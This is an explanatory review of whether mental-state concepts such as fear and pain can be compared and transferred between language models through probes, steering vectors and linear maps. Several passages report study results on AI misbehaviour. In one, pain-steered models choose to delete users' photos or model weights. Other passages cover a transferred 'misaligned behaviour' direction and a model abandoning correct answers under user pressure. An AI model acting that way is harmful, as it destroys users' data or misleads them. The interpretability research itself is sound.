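# Transferring probes, steering vectors and sparse-autoencoder features for mental-state concepts across models

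## What would it mean for two models to share a concept such as belief or pain?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. To produce the next word, it computes long lists of numbers from the prompt. Researchers can find patterns in those numbers that go with recognisable ideas, such as whether a statement is true, whether a review is favourable, or whether a character in a story is afraid. A mental-state concept is a model's representation of a kind of mental state, such as fear, belief or pain. Having the concept does not imply being in the state.

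Two models of different sizes, trained by different companies on partly different data, might both have a concept of fear without having the same one. Whether they share it matters partly for practical reasons. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, point out that researchers usually build a detector or a control for one model and start from scratch on the next, so a finding about one model's internals is no evidence about any other. If models shared concepts, a finding about one would be evidence about the others.

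### From texts to directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The 11 models that Armstrong and colleagues compared have between 16 and 80 layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each layer reads from a running vector, called the residual stream, and adds its result back in. At any point, this vector is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one piece of input. It has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. For a sentence or a story, researchers take the activation at the last token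 or average over the tokens.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how fear shows up in a model's activations. She collects texts about frightened people and some neutral texts, runs both sets through the model, averages the activations of each set at one layer, and subtracts:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{fear}} - \bar{h}_{\text{neutral}}$$

Taking the mean difference is the simplest way to get a direction, meaning a vector in activation space along which a concept varies. For example, if each activation has only two numbers, and the fear texts average (3, 1) and the neutral texts (1, 1), subtracting the neutral average from the fear average gives the direction (2, 0).

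Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic did this on a large scale in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across emotions. Some of what remained was unrelated to emotion, so they also removed the directions along which emotionally neutral text varies most. The resulting "afraid" vector pushes the model's output towards tokens such as "panic" and "terror".

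Researchers can use the same direction as a probe or as a steering vector. A probe is a simple, usually linear classifier that detects the concept in an activation. It multiplies the direction and the activation number by number, adds up the products, and compares the total with a threshold. In the toy case, the threshold is 4, the score of the point midway between the two averages. A new text with activation (2.8, 0.5) scores 5.6, so the probe classifies it as fearful. To steer the model, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model is writing, which makes a story about filling in a form anxious, for example.

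Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found in three models that the direction that best detects truthfulness or sentiment is not the one that best steers it. A probe works better when it gives less weight to directions in which texts of one class already vary a lot, and it can use anything that correlates with the concept. For example, if most of the frightening stories are set at night, a probe for fear can rely on darkness, but steering the model towards darkness won't necessarily make anyone in the story afraid.

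Unlike the approaches above, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require the researcher to name the concept in advance. It is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite activations as sums of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Each item is called a feature, and people label features afterwards by looking at the texts that activate them. For example, they might label a feature "fear" if it responds to frightened characters. These labels can mislead. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked through labelled features in three models and found that those marked "pain and suffering" often encoded something else.

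### Why the numbers do not line up

Directly comparing the vectors for fear in two models does not show whether the models share the concept. The vectors often differ in length, for example 2,048 numbers in one model and 4,096 in the other. Even when the lengths match, each model's axes are arbitrary, so numbers in the same position need not correspond.

We can rotate the toy model's whole activation space by a quarter turn, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x), and adjust every layer to undo the rotation when it reads activations and reapply it when it writes them. The new model produces exactly the same text as the old one. But its activations now average (−1, 3) on fear texts and (−1, 1) on neutral texts, so its fear direction is (0, 2), where the old one was (2, 0). The usual measure of match between directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same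 way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The cosine between the old and new fear directions is 0, even though the two models differ only in the coordinates they use for their activations.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues noted in 2021 that a transformer's residual stream can be rotated without changing the model's behavior, provided the matrices that read from and write to it are rotated to match. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tested this in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023) by applying a random rotation to the matrices of a 200-million-parameter model. Its prediction error changed by less than it varies between training runs with different random starts. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running models at low numerical precision, relies on a theorem that establishes the same fact. Training does make some coordinates distinctive. In the 2023 experiments, a typical layer had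 extreme values in 20 to 60 of its 1,280 coordinates, which the three researchers provisionally attributed to the training algorithm. But these few coordinates can't be used to work out where one model's representation of fear should lie in another model.

In a space of thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to a right angle. So we should expect a cosine near zero between model A's fear direction and model B's whether or not the models share the concept. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for six emotions, including fear, from models that handle both images and text. Vectors for the same emotion in two of the models, Ministral-3 and Qwen3-VL, had cosines near zero. After the researchers translated one model's space into the other's, using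 a map fitted on generic photographs, the cosines rose to between 0.40 and 0.55.

Rotating a model's representations preserves the relations between them. For example, if fear is closer to surprise than to happiness before the rotation, it still is afterward.

### Why anyone expects agreement

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compared relations of this kind in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They listed each item's nearest neighbours in one model's space and in another's, then measured how far the lists overlapped. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were also more alike. Better language models also matched vision models more closely when compared on Wikipedia pictures and their captions. Huh and colleagues proposed that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, meaning a model of the probabilities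 of the events that produce the data. Two of their reasons are that fewer representations suit all the tasks as the number of tasks grows, and that larger models are more likely to reach the best representation. They relate the idea to convergent realism, the view in philosophy of science that science is converging on the truth. Some people further infer that concepts found by independent learners correspond to real divisions in the world.

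Researchers dispute the Platonic Representation Hypothesis even as a claim about measurements. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected the similarity scores for chance. Most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the convergence may have disappeared because of how the correction handles a search for the best-matching layers, and they consider overall convergence an open question. Neither result establishes whether models share concepts such as fear or pain, because two models could agree on the neighbours of most sentences and still differ on a few psychological concepts.

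### What "the model represents pain" can mean

Before asking whether two models share a concept of pain, one has to say which of several things the concept is supposed to be.

On the most modest reading, two models share a concept of pain if both represent pain described in text. A model can more easily continue a story about someone cutting their finger if its activations represent that the person is hurt. Such a representation is unsurprising, and it concerns the character, not the model. The "afraid" vector is mostly of this sort. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their emotion vectors track whichever emotion matters at the current point in the text and do not, by themselves, track the state of any one person, including the AI assistant. Even this reading may claim too much, because *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that the method cannot distinguish a representation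 of an emotion from a representation of the kind of situation in which people have it.

A model might also ascribe pain to itself. Tagliabue and colleagues designed their study to find a representation of pain as something happening now and "to me", reasoning that one can represent anyone's pain but can only have one's own. They measured the pain direction they had found in each of 25 models on 420 short conversations. It responded when the user insulted or gaslit the model but not when the user was the one suffering, while directions for fear and negative emotion tended to show the opposite pattern. The result is suggestive, but they took the measurement just before the model replied, and they concede that it does not separate the model's own pain from the pain of whoever is speaking. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, found the self-directed pattern in some early and middle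 layers of three models, but the late layers contradicted it.

Two models could also share a state that works as pain does in people and animals, where it disrupts ordinary behaviour and drives attempts to make it stop. Testing whether anything in a model plays this role requires intervening on the model. When Tagliabue and colleagues steered fine-tuned models with the pain direction, the models chose buttons that delete a user's photographs, another model's weights or their own weights in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with at most 5% without steering. The researchers think this looks more like a breakdown of harm avoidance than an effort to escape, so it matches at most the disruptive part of pain's role. Ferrara adds that the largest model he tested never named the injected pain in 2,880 trials, although a probe could read it from the activations almost perfectly. *Do Large Language Models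 Have Emotions?* (2026) makes a similar argument about emotions, that the vectors in Claude alter its output without the reorganisation of attention, decision speed and motivation that emotions cause in animals.

As with pain, "belief" can refer to three different things in a model. The model can encode that a character thinks the keys are in the drawer, it can encode that it holds some opinion itself, and it can have an internal state that guides its answers as a belief would. Finding any of these, for pain or for belief, does not show that the model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues make the same point about what they call functional emotions, which are patterns of behaviour that resemble those of a person under an emotion and are mediated by the model's emotion concepts.

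### Four kinds of evidence

Suppose we want to know whether models A and B share a concept, and take fear as the example again. Four kinds of evidence are relevant, and each is a stricter test than the one before.

The easiest standard to meet is replication, which requires only that the same method, run separately in each model, finds a direction every time. Tagliabue and colleagues did this for pain in 25 models from five families. Their main direction separated pain sentences from control sentences with an AUC between 0.93 and 1.00. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen pain sentence scores above a randomly chosen control, so 0.5 is guessing.) But the two sets of sentences also differ in their words. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) applied the method to static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near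 it in text. Averaging the vectors of the words in each sentence, which ignores their order, gave an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88. The success in 25 models may therefore show mainly that all of them picked up the same vocabulary. Tagliabue and colleagues answer that the word vectors do not reproduce the contrast between harm to the model and harm to the user. That is a fair reply, though it defends more than the separation score. Replication also never compares model A's direction with model B's.

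One can start comparing two models by checking whether they arrange related concepts similarly, for instance whether both place fear near surprise and far from happiness. Xing and colleagues measured this for their six emotions with CKA, a standard index of similarity between two such arrangements, and got scores between 0.94 and 1.00 across three models given the same stimuli. Such high scores need careful interpretation, because Gröger and colleagues show that the score expected from unrelated data grows with the number of dimensions and shrinks with the number of items, and six items in thousands of dimensions is close to the worst case. Architecture alone can also make models resemble each other. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained models with random weights were more alike than trained ones. Two models can also arrange the emotions similarly but use that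 arrangement differently.

Next, researchers can transfer A's fear direction into B, using a map between the two activation spaces, and test whether it still detects fear there. The map should be concept-blind, meaning fitted on material without labels for the concept, because otherwise it may have fear built into it. The transferred direction's performance is compared with that of B's native direction, the one found in B itself. Sadeghi and Becker fitted maps on neutral text and found that transferred probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81% to 91% of the native probe's performance above chance. A transferred probe that works shows that the information is present in a corresponding place in B, but B may not use it. Armstrong and colleagues cite work by Usama and Chang in which information common to several models could be read from each but had little influence on what the models predicted.

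The most demanding test is whether steering B with A's fear direction produces the specific change that fear should produce. The change has to be specific because a large enough push in any direction changes something. Armstrong and colleagues discuss a 2026 study in which Syed transferred a direction for misaligned behaviour between four model families. Behaviour changed, but random directions changed it about as much. Armstrong and colleagues got a more specific effect when they transferred a direction for refusing requests across 100 pairs of models. It achieved 54% or 102% of the effect of the target model's own direction, depending on the texts used to build the map, against at most 1% for control directions. Refusal is not a mental state, but Xing and colleagues report that transferred emotion vectors also keep their effects. Steering seems harder to transfer than probing. It kept a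 smaller share of its effect than probing did in 11 of Sadeghi and Becker's 12 model pairs, although nine of the pairs were inconclusive by the criteria they had fixed beforehand.

If the map that transfers a fear vector to B works just as well for unrelated concepts, the vector's success in steering B may show that the two layers are alike as a whole and very little about fear. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, fitted a single rotation between two models on 1,446 ordinary words and used it to transfer a vector for "elephant" minus "dog", which had played no part in the fitting. When they added this vector to the second model's internal representation of a dog photograph, the model answered "elephant". Successful transfer also doesn't settle which of the three readings of "represents pain" applies, because a direction for pain described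 in stories could transfer just as well as a direction for anything closer to the models' own condition.

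## Do different models arrange emotions in the same way?

Researchers can compare how two models arrange emotions without mapping between their activation spaces, because each model's own vectors determine which emotions are close together in that model.

### Comparing tables of distances

The usual method is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which the neuroscientists Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced in 2008. The researcher finds a vector for each concept in model A and works out the distance between every pair. A common choice of distance is one minus the cosine:

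$$d^A_{ij} = 1 - \frac{v^A_i \cdot v^A_j}{\lVert v^A_i\rVert\,\lVert v^A_j\rVert}$$

This is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite ones. She fills in the same table for model B and correlates the two, counting each pair of concepts once:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(A,B) = \mathrm{corr}\left(\{d^A_{ij}\}_{i<j},\ \{d^B_{ij}\}_{i<j}\right)$$

Many studies use a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the distances between emotions. A score of 1 means that both models order all the pairs identically from closest to farthest, and a score near 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

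Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares tables of inner products instead, the same sums that a probe computes. Stack model A's vectors as the rows of a matrix $X$ and model B's, in the same order, as the rows of $Y$, and subtract from each column its average. The tables $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$ then hold the inner products for every pair of concepts, and

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

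CKA ranges from 0 to 1, but unrelated data can score well above 0 when there are few concepts. Inner products grow with vector length, so CKA gives the most weight to the axes along which the concepts differ most.

Suppose model A places four emotions in a plane, with pleasant emotions on the right and intense ones at the top. Model B has the same arrangement, rotated by 90 degrees.

| Emotion | Model A | Model B | Cosine between the two |
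|---|---|---|---|
| delighted | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | 0 |
| calm | (2, −1) | (1, 2) | 0 |
| afraid | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) | 0 |
| sad | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) | 0 |

In both models, "delighted" is 0.4 from "calm", 1.6 from "afraid" and 2 from "sad", and the other three distances between these emotions also match. RSA and CKA are both exactly 1, although the cosines between the two models' vectors show no similarity. The emotion vectors of Xing and colleagues come close to this pattern.

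### From Claude to open models

Sofroniew and colleagues used RSA within a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They computed the cosine between every pair of their 171 emotion vectors at each of 14 layers, compared the results across layers, and found much the same arrangement from the early-middle layers to the late ones. Fear is close to anxiety and joy is close to excitement, while joy and sadness have a negative cosine.

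Sofroniew and colleagues summarised the arrangement using principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component accounted for 26% of the variation among Claude's emotion vectors and tracked valence, or how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is. For 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, position on this component correlated with rated pleasantness at 0.81. The second component accounted for 15% of the variation and correlated at 0.66 with arousal, the intensity of an emotion. Psychologists have long described human emotions in terms of valence and arousal. The researchers were not especially surprised by the result, since they expected that a simple text-embedding model might show something similar, and they treated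 it as a sanity check on their vectors.

In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) repeated the extraction in two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote nine stories for each of the 171 emotions, and the researchers ran both sets of stories through both models. The first component's correlation with human valence ratings peaked at 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma, close to Claude's 0.81. The comparison with Claude is loose because the Apertus and Gemma values are the best over all layers and the ratings come from a different source.

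Two models can both match human ratings well without closely matching each other. If one model's scores correlate with the ratings at 0.76 and another's at 0.83, their correlation with each other could be as low as 0.27, because the two models may differ from the ratings in different ways.

The two models differed in where valence appears. In Apertus, the first component barely correlated with valence through the first half of the layers, then the correlation rose sharply. In Gemma, the correlation peaked early, and on the stories that Apertus had written it fell to near zero by layer 18 of 42. Yet CKA between any two of Gemma's layers never dropped below 0.73, so the overall arrangement of the emotions stayed fairly similar even as the first component stopped tracking valence. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that two layers can be similar without sharing a valence direction, and there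 is no reason to expect similarity to guarantee a shared direction when the layers belong to different models.

The correlation between arousal and the second component depended heavily on the set of stories. It was 0.41 to 0.45 in the two models on Gemma's stories, but at most 0.21 on Apertus's.

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, followed the original method more closely. He had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new stories and ran them through the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which was trained only to predict text, not to act as an assistant. The correlations were 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal, so a model doesn't need assistant training to develop this arrangement. However, he does not count arousal as replicated, because the second component no longer tracked it when he recomputed the components from the 45 rated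 emotions alone.

Hollowell compared the families into which an algorithm grouped emotion concepts for Gemma with the ten families that Sofroniew and colleagues had published for Claude. He could not compare his table with Claude's entry by entry because Anthropic has not released the model. The families matched with an average score of 0.66, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance. Repeated runs on Gemma from different random starting points matched each other only slightly better, at 0.69.

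A follow-up, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026), did compare whole tables, for six Gemma 2 models: three sizes, each in a base version and one tuned to follow instructions. With 171 emotions, each table has 14,535 pairs. The cosine between two models' tables was 0.992 to 0.996. To find out how much of the shortfall from 1 was sampling noise, Hollowell resampled the stories and compared each model with itself. This gave about 0.998, so the models do differ, but very little. They are also closely related, since Google trained all of them and taught the two smaller sizes to imitate a larger model.

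### How many dimensions emotions take up

If all emotions lay in a small space, it would be easier to say what two models share. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, looked for such a space in Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Ministral. They took neutral sentences rewritten to express various emotions, so that emotion was the main thing that varied. Of the thousands of dimensions in each model's activations, they kept the 50 directions with the most variation. They then tested whether emotions had the same directions in human-written text, using eight datasets that included Reddit comments, Hindi short stories and German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Average cosines with the original directions were between 0.83 and 0.94.

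Reichman and colleagues found that three model families each have an emotion space that stays consistent across languages and kinds of writing. They call this space universal, but they made each comparison within a single model, so the study leaves open whether the three spaces have the same shape.

Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found a less compact arrangement in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. They defined the distance between two emotions as the accuracy of a classifier trained to tell them apart from the model's activations on Reddit comments. A two-dimensional map of these distances matched human valence and arousal ratings better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32. But in Gemma the variation was spread over the equivalent of about 17 dimensions, out of a maximum of 19 for the 20 emotions used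 there.

Some of that spread probably comes from how distance was measured. The classifiers for Gemma were right more than 90% of the time on average, so most pairs of emotions counted as almost equally far apart, and placing 20 points at equal distances from one another takes 19 dimensions. With a different measure, the cosine between averaged vectors, Hollowell found that the variation among 171 emotions was spread over the equivalent of only seven or eight dimensions.

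### Twelve small models

*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) makes the widest comparison across unrelated families. It covers 12 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5, SmolLM2, Llama 3.2, Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B and Gemma-3 1B. Jeong gave every model the same short passages describing people in 21 states (20 emotions and "neutral") and recorded the activation at the last token. He averaged the activations for each state and subtracted the average over all 21. In each model he used the layer where the emotions were most distinct, which was 25% to 58% of the way through the model.

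That gives 210 distances per model. Excluding Gemma, the rank correlations between the instruction-tuned models' tables ranged from 0.74 (Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1) to 0.92 (the two Llamas) and averaged 0.83. Correlations between base and tuned versions of the same model were 0.92 or above. Each emotion takes part in 20 of the 210 distances, so the distances are not independent, and Jeong warns against applying ordinary significance tests to them. Even so, the agreement is substantial for models from four companies with different designs and training data.

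Gemma-3 1B base did not fit the pattern. Its table correlated at only about 0.20 with those of the other 11 models, including its own instruction-tuned version. Jeong does not take this to mean that Gemma has an unusual understanding of emotion. He measured how closely each model's activations point the same way by averaging the cosine between activations for 20 unrelated sentences, such as "Today is Tuesday." For Gemma-3 1B base, the average was 0.997. When activations are this similar, the differences between emotions are so small that rounding errors can obscure them. In the 16-bit arithmetic Jeong used, the model also stopped producing valid numbers from about layer 12 onward, though he took his vectors from layer 9.

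He first tried to correct for this by shifting and rescaling each table, which can't work because adding a constant to every entry or dividing every entry by a positive constant doesn't change the correlation between two tables. The correction would require removing the dominant direction from the vectors before computing the distances, which he did not do. He instead recommends treating correlations as unreliable when a model scores above 0.95 on this measure. This cutoff is rough, since the instruction-tuned Gemma scores 0.982 but its table still correlates with those of the other five families at 0.53 to 0.63, well above noise.

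Jeong also warns that the arrangement can depend on how the vectors are extracted. He took all these vectors while the models were reading. For two of the instruction-tuned models, he also had the model write stories about each emotion and recorded the activations halfway through its own text. The table from reading and the table from writing correlated at 0.091 in Mistral 7B and 0.355 in Llama 3.1 8B. By this measure, Mistral's arrangement of emotions when reading is much closer to Llama's when reading than to its own when writing.

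Small changes to the writing method had even larger effects. Jeong compared two versions that differed in eight settings, including the number of prompts, the layer and the token position, and their tables correlated at 0.02 in Mistral and 0.03 in Llama. When the versions differed only in whether the model's numbers were stored in 8 bits or 16, the correlation was 0.22 in Mistral and 0.53 in Llama.

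I would not read these figures as proof that a model has several emotion geometries.

Noise would explain them at least as well. Mistral's reading table agreed better with the 8-bit writing table (0.41) than with the 16-bit one (0.09), although the 8-bit comparison changes two things at once. There may also have been too few distinct stories. In the version he compared with reading, Jeong took ten stories from each of five prompts, but had the model always choose the most likely next token. That normally produces the same story every time, so the 50 stories per emotion may amount to little more than five. Resampling the stories, as Hollowell did, would show how closely writing tables built from different samples agree. Until someone does that, an RSA score from one study can't safely be compared with a score from another that used a different method.

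### Why matching tables are limited evidence

Even where the tables are reliable, they cover few concepts, and some of those are near-synonyms. Jeong's 21 concepts include "afraid", "anxious" and "nervous", and also "sad" and "gloomy". Any model that has learned English reasonably well will place such words close together.

A single strong axis can also produce most of the agreement. In the four-emotion example, suppose model C matches model A on pleasantness but has "afraid" at (−2, −1) and "sad" at (−2, 1), so that sadness is the more intense of the two. Across the four emotions, intensity in model C is then uncorrelated with intensity in model A. CKA is still 0.94, and the ordinary correlation between the distance tables is 0.88. The rank correlation is lower, at 0.5.

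Valence accounts for less of the variation in real models than in this example. CKA weights each axis by the square of its share of the variation, and Hollowell's figures for Gemma 2 27B suggest that two such models would score about 0.6 if they shared only valence. The near-perfect agreement within the Gemma 2 family must therefore involve more than valence. Jeong's correlations are harder to judge because he computed them without removing valence.

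Much of the shared arrangement may come from vocabulary. Hollowell built emotion vectors from the stories by averaging only the fixed token vectors that enter a model's first layer. In all six Gemma 2 models, the first component of these emotion vectors already correlated with valence at 0.48 to 0.51. The correlation with arousal was at most 0.18, which is not distinguishable from chance. Two-thirds of the way through the models, the correlation had risen to between 0.71 and 0.78 for valence and between 0.36 and 0.67 for arousal. Arousal therefore depends more on the models' own processing. It is also less stable than valence, and in the smallest base model its correlation rose from 0.50 to 0.66 from one layer to the next.

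Hollowell also tried matching emotions by word counts, without a language model. He described each emotion using word counts from stories on half of the topics, then looked for the closest match among descriptions built from the other half. This picked out the right emotion from 171 about 88% of the time, and removing the names of emotions made no difference. Barenholtz got a similar result by averaging static word vectors, which separated each of 12 emotions from the others with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88. The stories he used avoid naming the emotion, but a story about a desperate man still contains the words that usually surround desperation.

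Models given the same stories could therefore produce similar tables because the stories use similar words. Jeong lists three explanations for the agreement he found: learning to predict text may lead to this arrangement, the models' training data may overlap, or the arrangement may be a property of human language that any model of it will learn. His data do not favour one over the others.

Some evidence suggests that emotion vectors reflect more than vocabulary. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude a message from someone who had taken Tylenol for pain and felt great, changing only the dose. In the later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active at 8,000 mg than at 1,000 mg. Averaged word vectors could hardly account for this, since the messages were otherwise identical. But a table built from averages over many stories does not test for this sensitivity, so two models could have matching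 tables even if only one model's "terrified" vector responded to the overdose.

A table also doesn't show how emotion vectors affect a model's behavior. Sofroniew and colleagues tested this in Claude by steering. They asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and converted its choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Van der Ben and colleagues leave such tests to future work, and Hollowell restricts both of his studies to how the models represent emotion.

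Jeong compared how two models behave under repeated pressure from a user. Qwen 2.5 1.5B gave up a correct factual answer in eight of ten scenarios and Llama 3.2 3B in two, although their emotion tables correlated at 0.81. Jeong infers that the difference in behaviour arises after the emotion representation, in how each model uses it. That is possible, but the evidence comes from only one pair of models, and giving in about a fact may have little to do with emotion vectors.

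## How is a probe or a steering vector carried from one model to another?

To test whether a direction from one model works in another, a researcher has to transfer it from model A (the source) to model B (the target). Comparing tables of distances can't test this because it transfers nothing between the models.

To carry a direction from model A to model B, a researcher runs both models on the same texts, picks a layer in each, and fits a map from A's activations to B's. She then applies the map to A's direction and compares the mapped direction with the one found directly in B. Her choices at each step can change the result.

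### Pairing the activations

Models usually split text into tokens differently, so the fifth token in A may not match the fifth token in B. Sadeghi and Becker therefore recorded only the activation at the last token of each text, by which point both models have read the same words. They used 8,000 Wikipedia sentences, each once in full and once cut off halfway, which gave 16,000 pairs of activations. They fitted their maps on 12,800 of these pairs and used the rest to check the fit.

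Researchers commonly pair layers at the same relative depth, for example halfway through each model. Sadeghi and Becker chose a depth of about 44% before running their tests. They later tried ten depths within each model and found that depth matters much more for steering than for probing. In Llama 3.1 8B, a truthfulness probe at layer 28 of 32 had an AUC of 0.94, only 0.02 below the best layer's. But steering towards truthfulness at layer 28 had about a fortieth of the effect it had at layer 10.

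A small network can also learn which layers of two models correspond. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) trained such a network for 42 ordered pairs of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. It rebuilds each target layer from a weighted mix of source layers, and the weights usually spread over a band of neighbouring layers. For models of similar size, the rebuilt activation was closer to the correct activation than to that of any other test prompt 83% of the time, compared with 73% when the researchers matched layers by relative depth. The gain for probes was smaller. A transferred probe for wrong answers to trivia questions had an average AUC of 0.66 to 0.69 with learned layers and 0.65 to 0.66 with fixed ones.

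### Fitting the map

Ridge regression finds the matrix $M$ and offset $b$ that best predict B's activations from A's, while keeping the entries of $M$ small:

$$\min_{M,\,b}\ \sum_x \lVert h_B(x) - M h_A(x) - b\rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert M\rVert_F^2$$

Here $x$ runs over the fitting texts, $\lVert M\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $M$, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily to penalise them. If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' activations, with the average subtracted from each column, the solution is

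$$M^\top = (X^\top X + \alpha I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

The penalty is needed because A's activations hardly vary along many directions, and without it the map would fit large entries to noise. But the penalty also shrinks some directions that matter. If the squared variation along a principal component of A's activations sums to $s$, ridge regression multiplies that component by $s/(s+\alpha)$. A concept that the fitting texts barely cover can therefore come out much too small.

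An orthogonal map only rotates or reflects, so it can't shrink anything when the models have equally long activations. To find it, one multiplies the centred activations of the two models together and applies a singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a rotation, a stretch along each axis, and another rotation:

$$\sum_x \big(h_B(x)-\bar h_B\big)\big(h_A(x)-\bar h_A\big)^\top = U S V^\top, \qquad Q = U V^\top$$

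Leaving out the stretch $S$ gives the orthogonal map $Q$ that best lines up the two sets of activations. If B's activations have more dimensions than A's, $Q$ maps A's whole space into B's and preserves lengths and angles. If they have fewer, $Q$ drops some of A's dimensions.

The orthogonal map is much less flexible than the ridge map. It fits badly if B stretches some of A's directions, but it is less able to fit noise.

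### Choosing what to fit it on

In 2013, before large language models, Mikolov and colleagues fitted a linear map between two learned spaces to match word vectors between languages. In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used ordinary least squares, which is ridge regression without the penalty, to transfer steering vectors for eleven concepts, including happiness and fear, among Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. By their count, the transferred vectors failed to move the target model's output towards the concept in only 4 of 216 cases.

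In those tests, the researchers fitted each map on the same contrasting texts they had used to compute the steering vector, which makes success much less informative. If there are fewer texts than numbers in an activation, least squares can usually match every text's activation in B exactly. The map then also turns A's mean difference on those texts into B's mean difference, which is B's native vector, regardless of what the two models have in common. Some of the results are consistent with this. Llama 2 chose the corrigible answer with a probability of 91.2% with its own corrigibility vector and 91.4% with transferred vectors.

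Huang and colleagues also fitted maps on texts about a different concept. With these maps, 17 of 216 cases failed, but that count only records whether the output moved at all. For the two emotions, fear and happiness, the effect was far smaller than with maps fitted on the emotion's own texts. GPT-4o mini rated how strongly each output expressed the emotion, from 0 to 10. Transferred fear vectors raised the rating by an average of 3.8 points over the six pairs of models when the maps were fitted on texts about fear, but by only 0.4 points with the other maps. For happiness, the gain fell from 3.4 points to 1.3. These results show that a test with maps fitted on the concept's own texts can greatly overstate how well a vector transfers. They don't show that the models represent fear differently, because the other concept's texts may have been too narrow to fit a good map.

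Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fitted a map between models using their unembedding vectors, without any texts. A language model has an unembedding vector for every token, and it scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of that token's vector with the last layer's activation. Models in the same family often share a list of tokens, so their unembedding vectors can be paired token by token. Lee and colleagues fitted the map by least squares on 100,000 tokens and used it to transfer steering vectors between sizes of Llama 3 and between sizes of GPT-2. In most cases the transferred vectors had effects similar to those of steering vectors made in the receiving model.

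They explain this by how steering affects the output. Adding a token's unembedding vector to the last activation makes that token more likely, and a vector added earlier can survive to the end because each layer adds to the residual stream. A steering vector that works by favouring certain words should therefore transfer if those words' unembedding vectors are arranged similarly in both models. For example, after they transferred a vector for preferring immediate rewards from the 8-billion-parameter Llama to the 3-billion-parameter one, its nearest tokens included "simpler" and "immediate". It is less clear that transfer would work for a concept that affects a model's choices without favouring particular words.

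### Two rules for carrying a direction

A map translates activations, and neither a steering vector nor a probe is an activation. They need different rules.

A steering vector is a displacement. If adding $\delta$ moves A's activation from $h_A$ to $h_A + \delta$, the mapped activation in B moves from $Mh_A + b$ to $M(h_A + \delta) + b$. The offset cancels, leaving a change of $M\delta$, so a steering vector goes forward through the map:

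$$\delta_B = M_{A\to B}\,\delta_A$$

A probe $w_A$ is a scoring function, which turns an activation into the number $w_A^\top h_A$. In B we only have $h_B$, so we first have to translate it back into A's space with a reverse map:

$$w_A^\top h_A \approx w_A^\top\big(M_{B\to A}h_B + b_{B\to A}\big) = \big(M_{B\to A}^\top w_A\big)^\top h_B + \text{constant}$$

The constant shifts every score equally and doesn't affect which texts score higher. The probe to use in B is therefore

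$$w_B = M_{B\to A}^\top\, w_A$$

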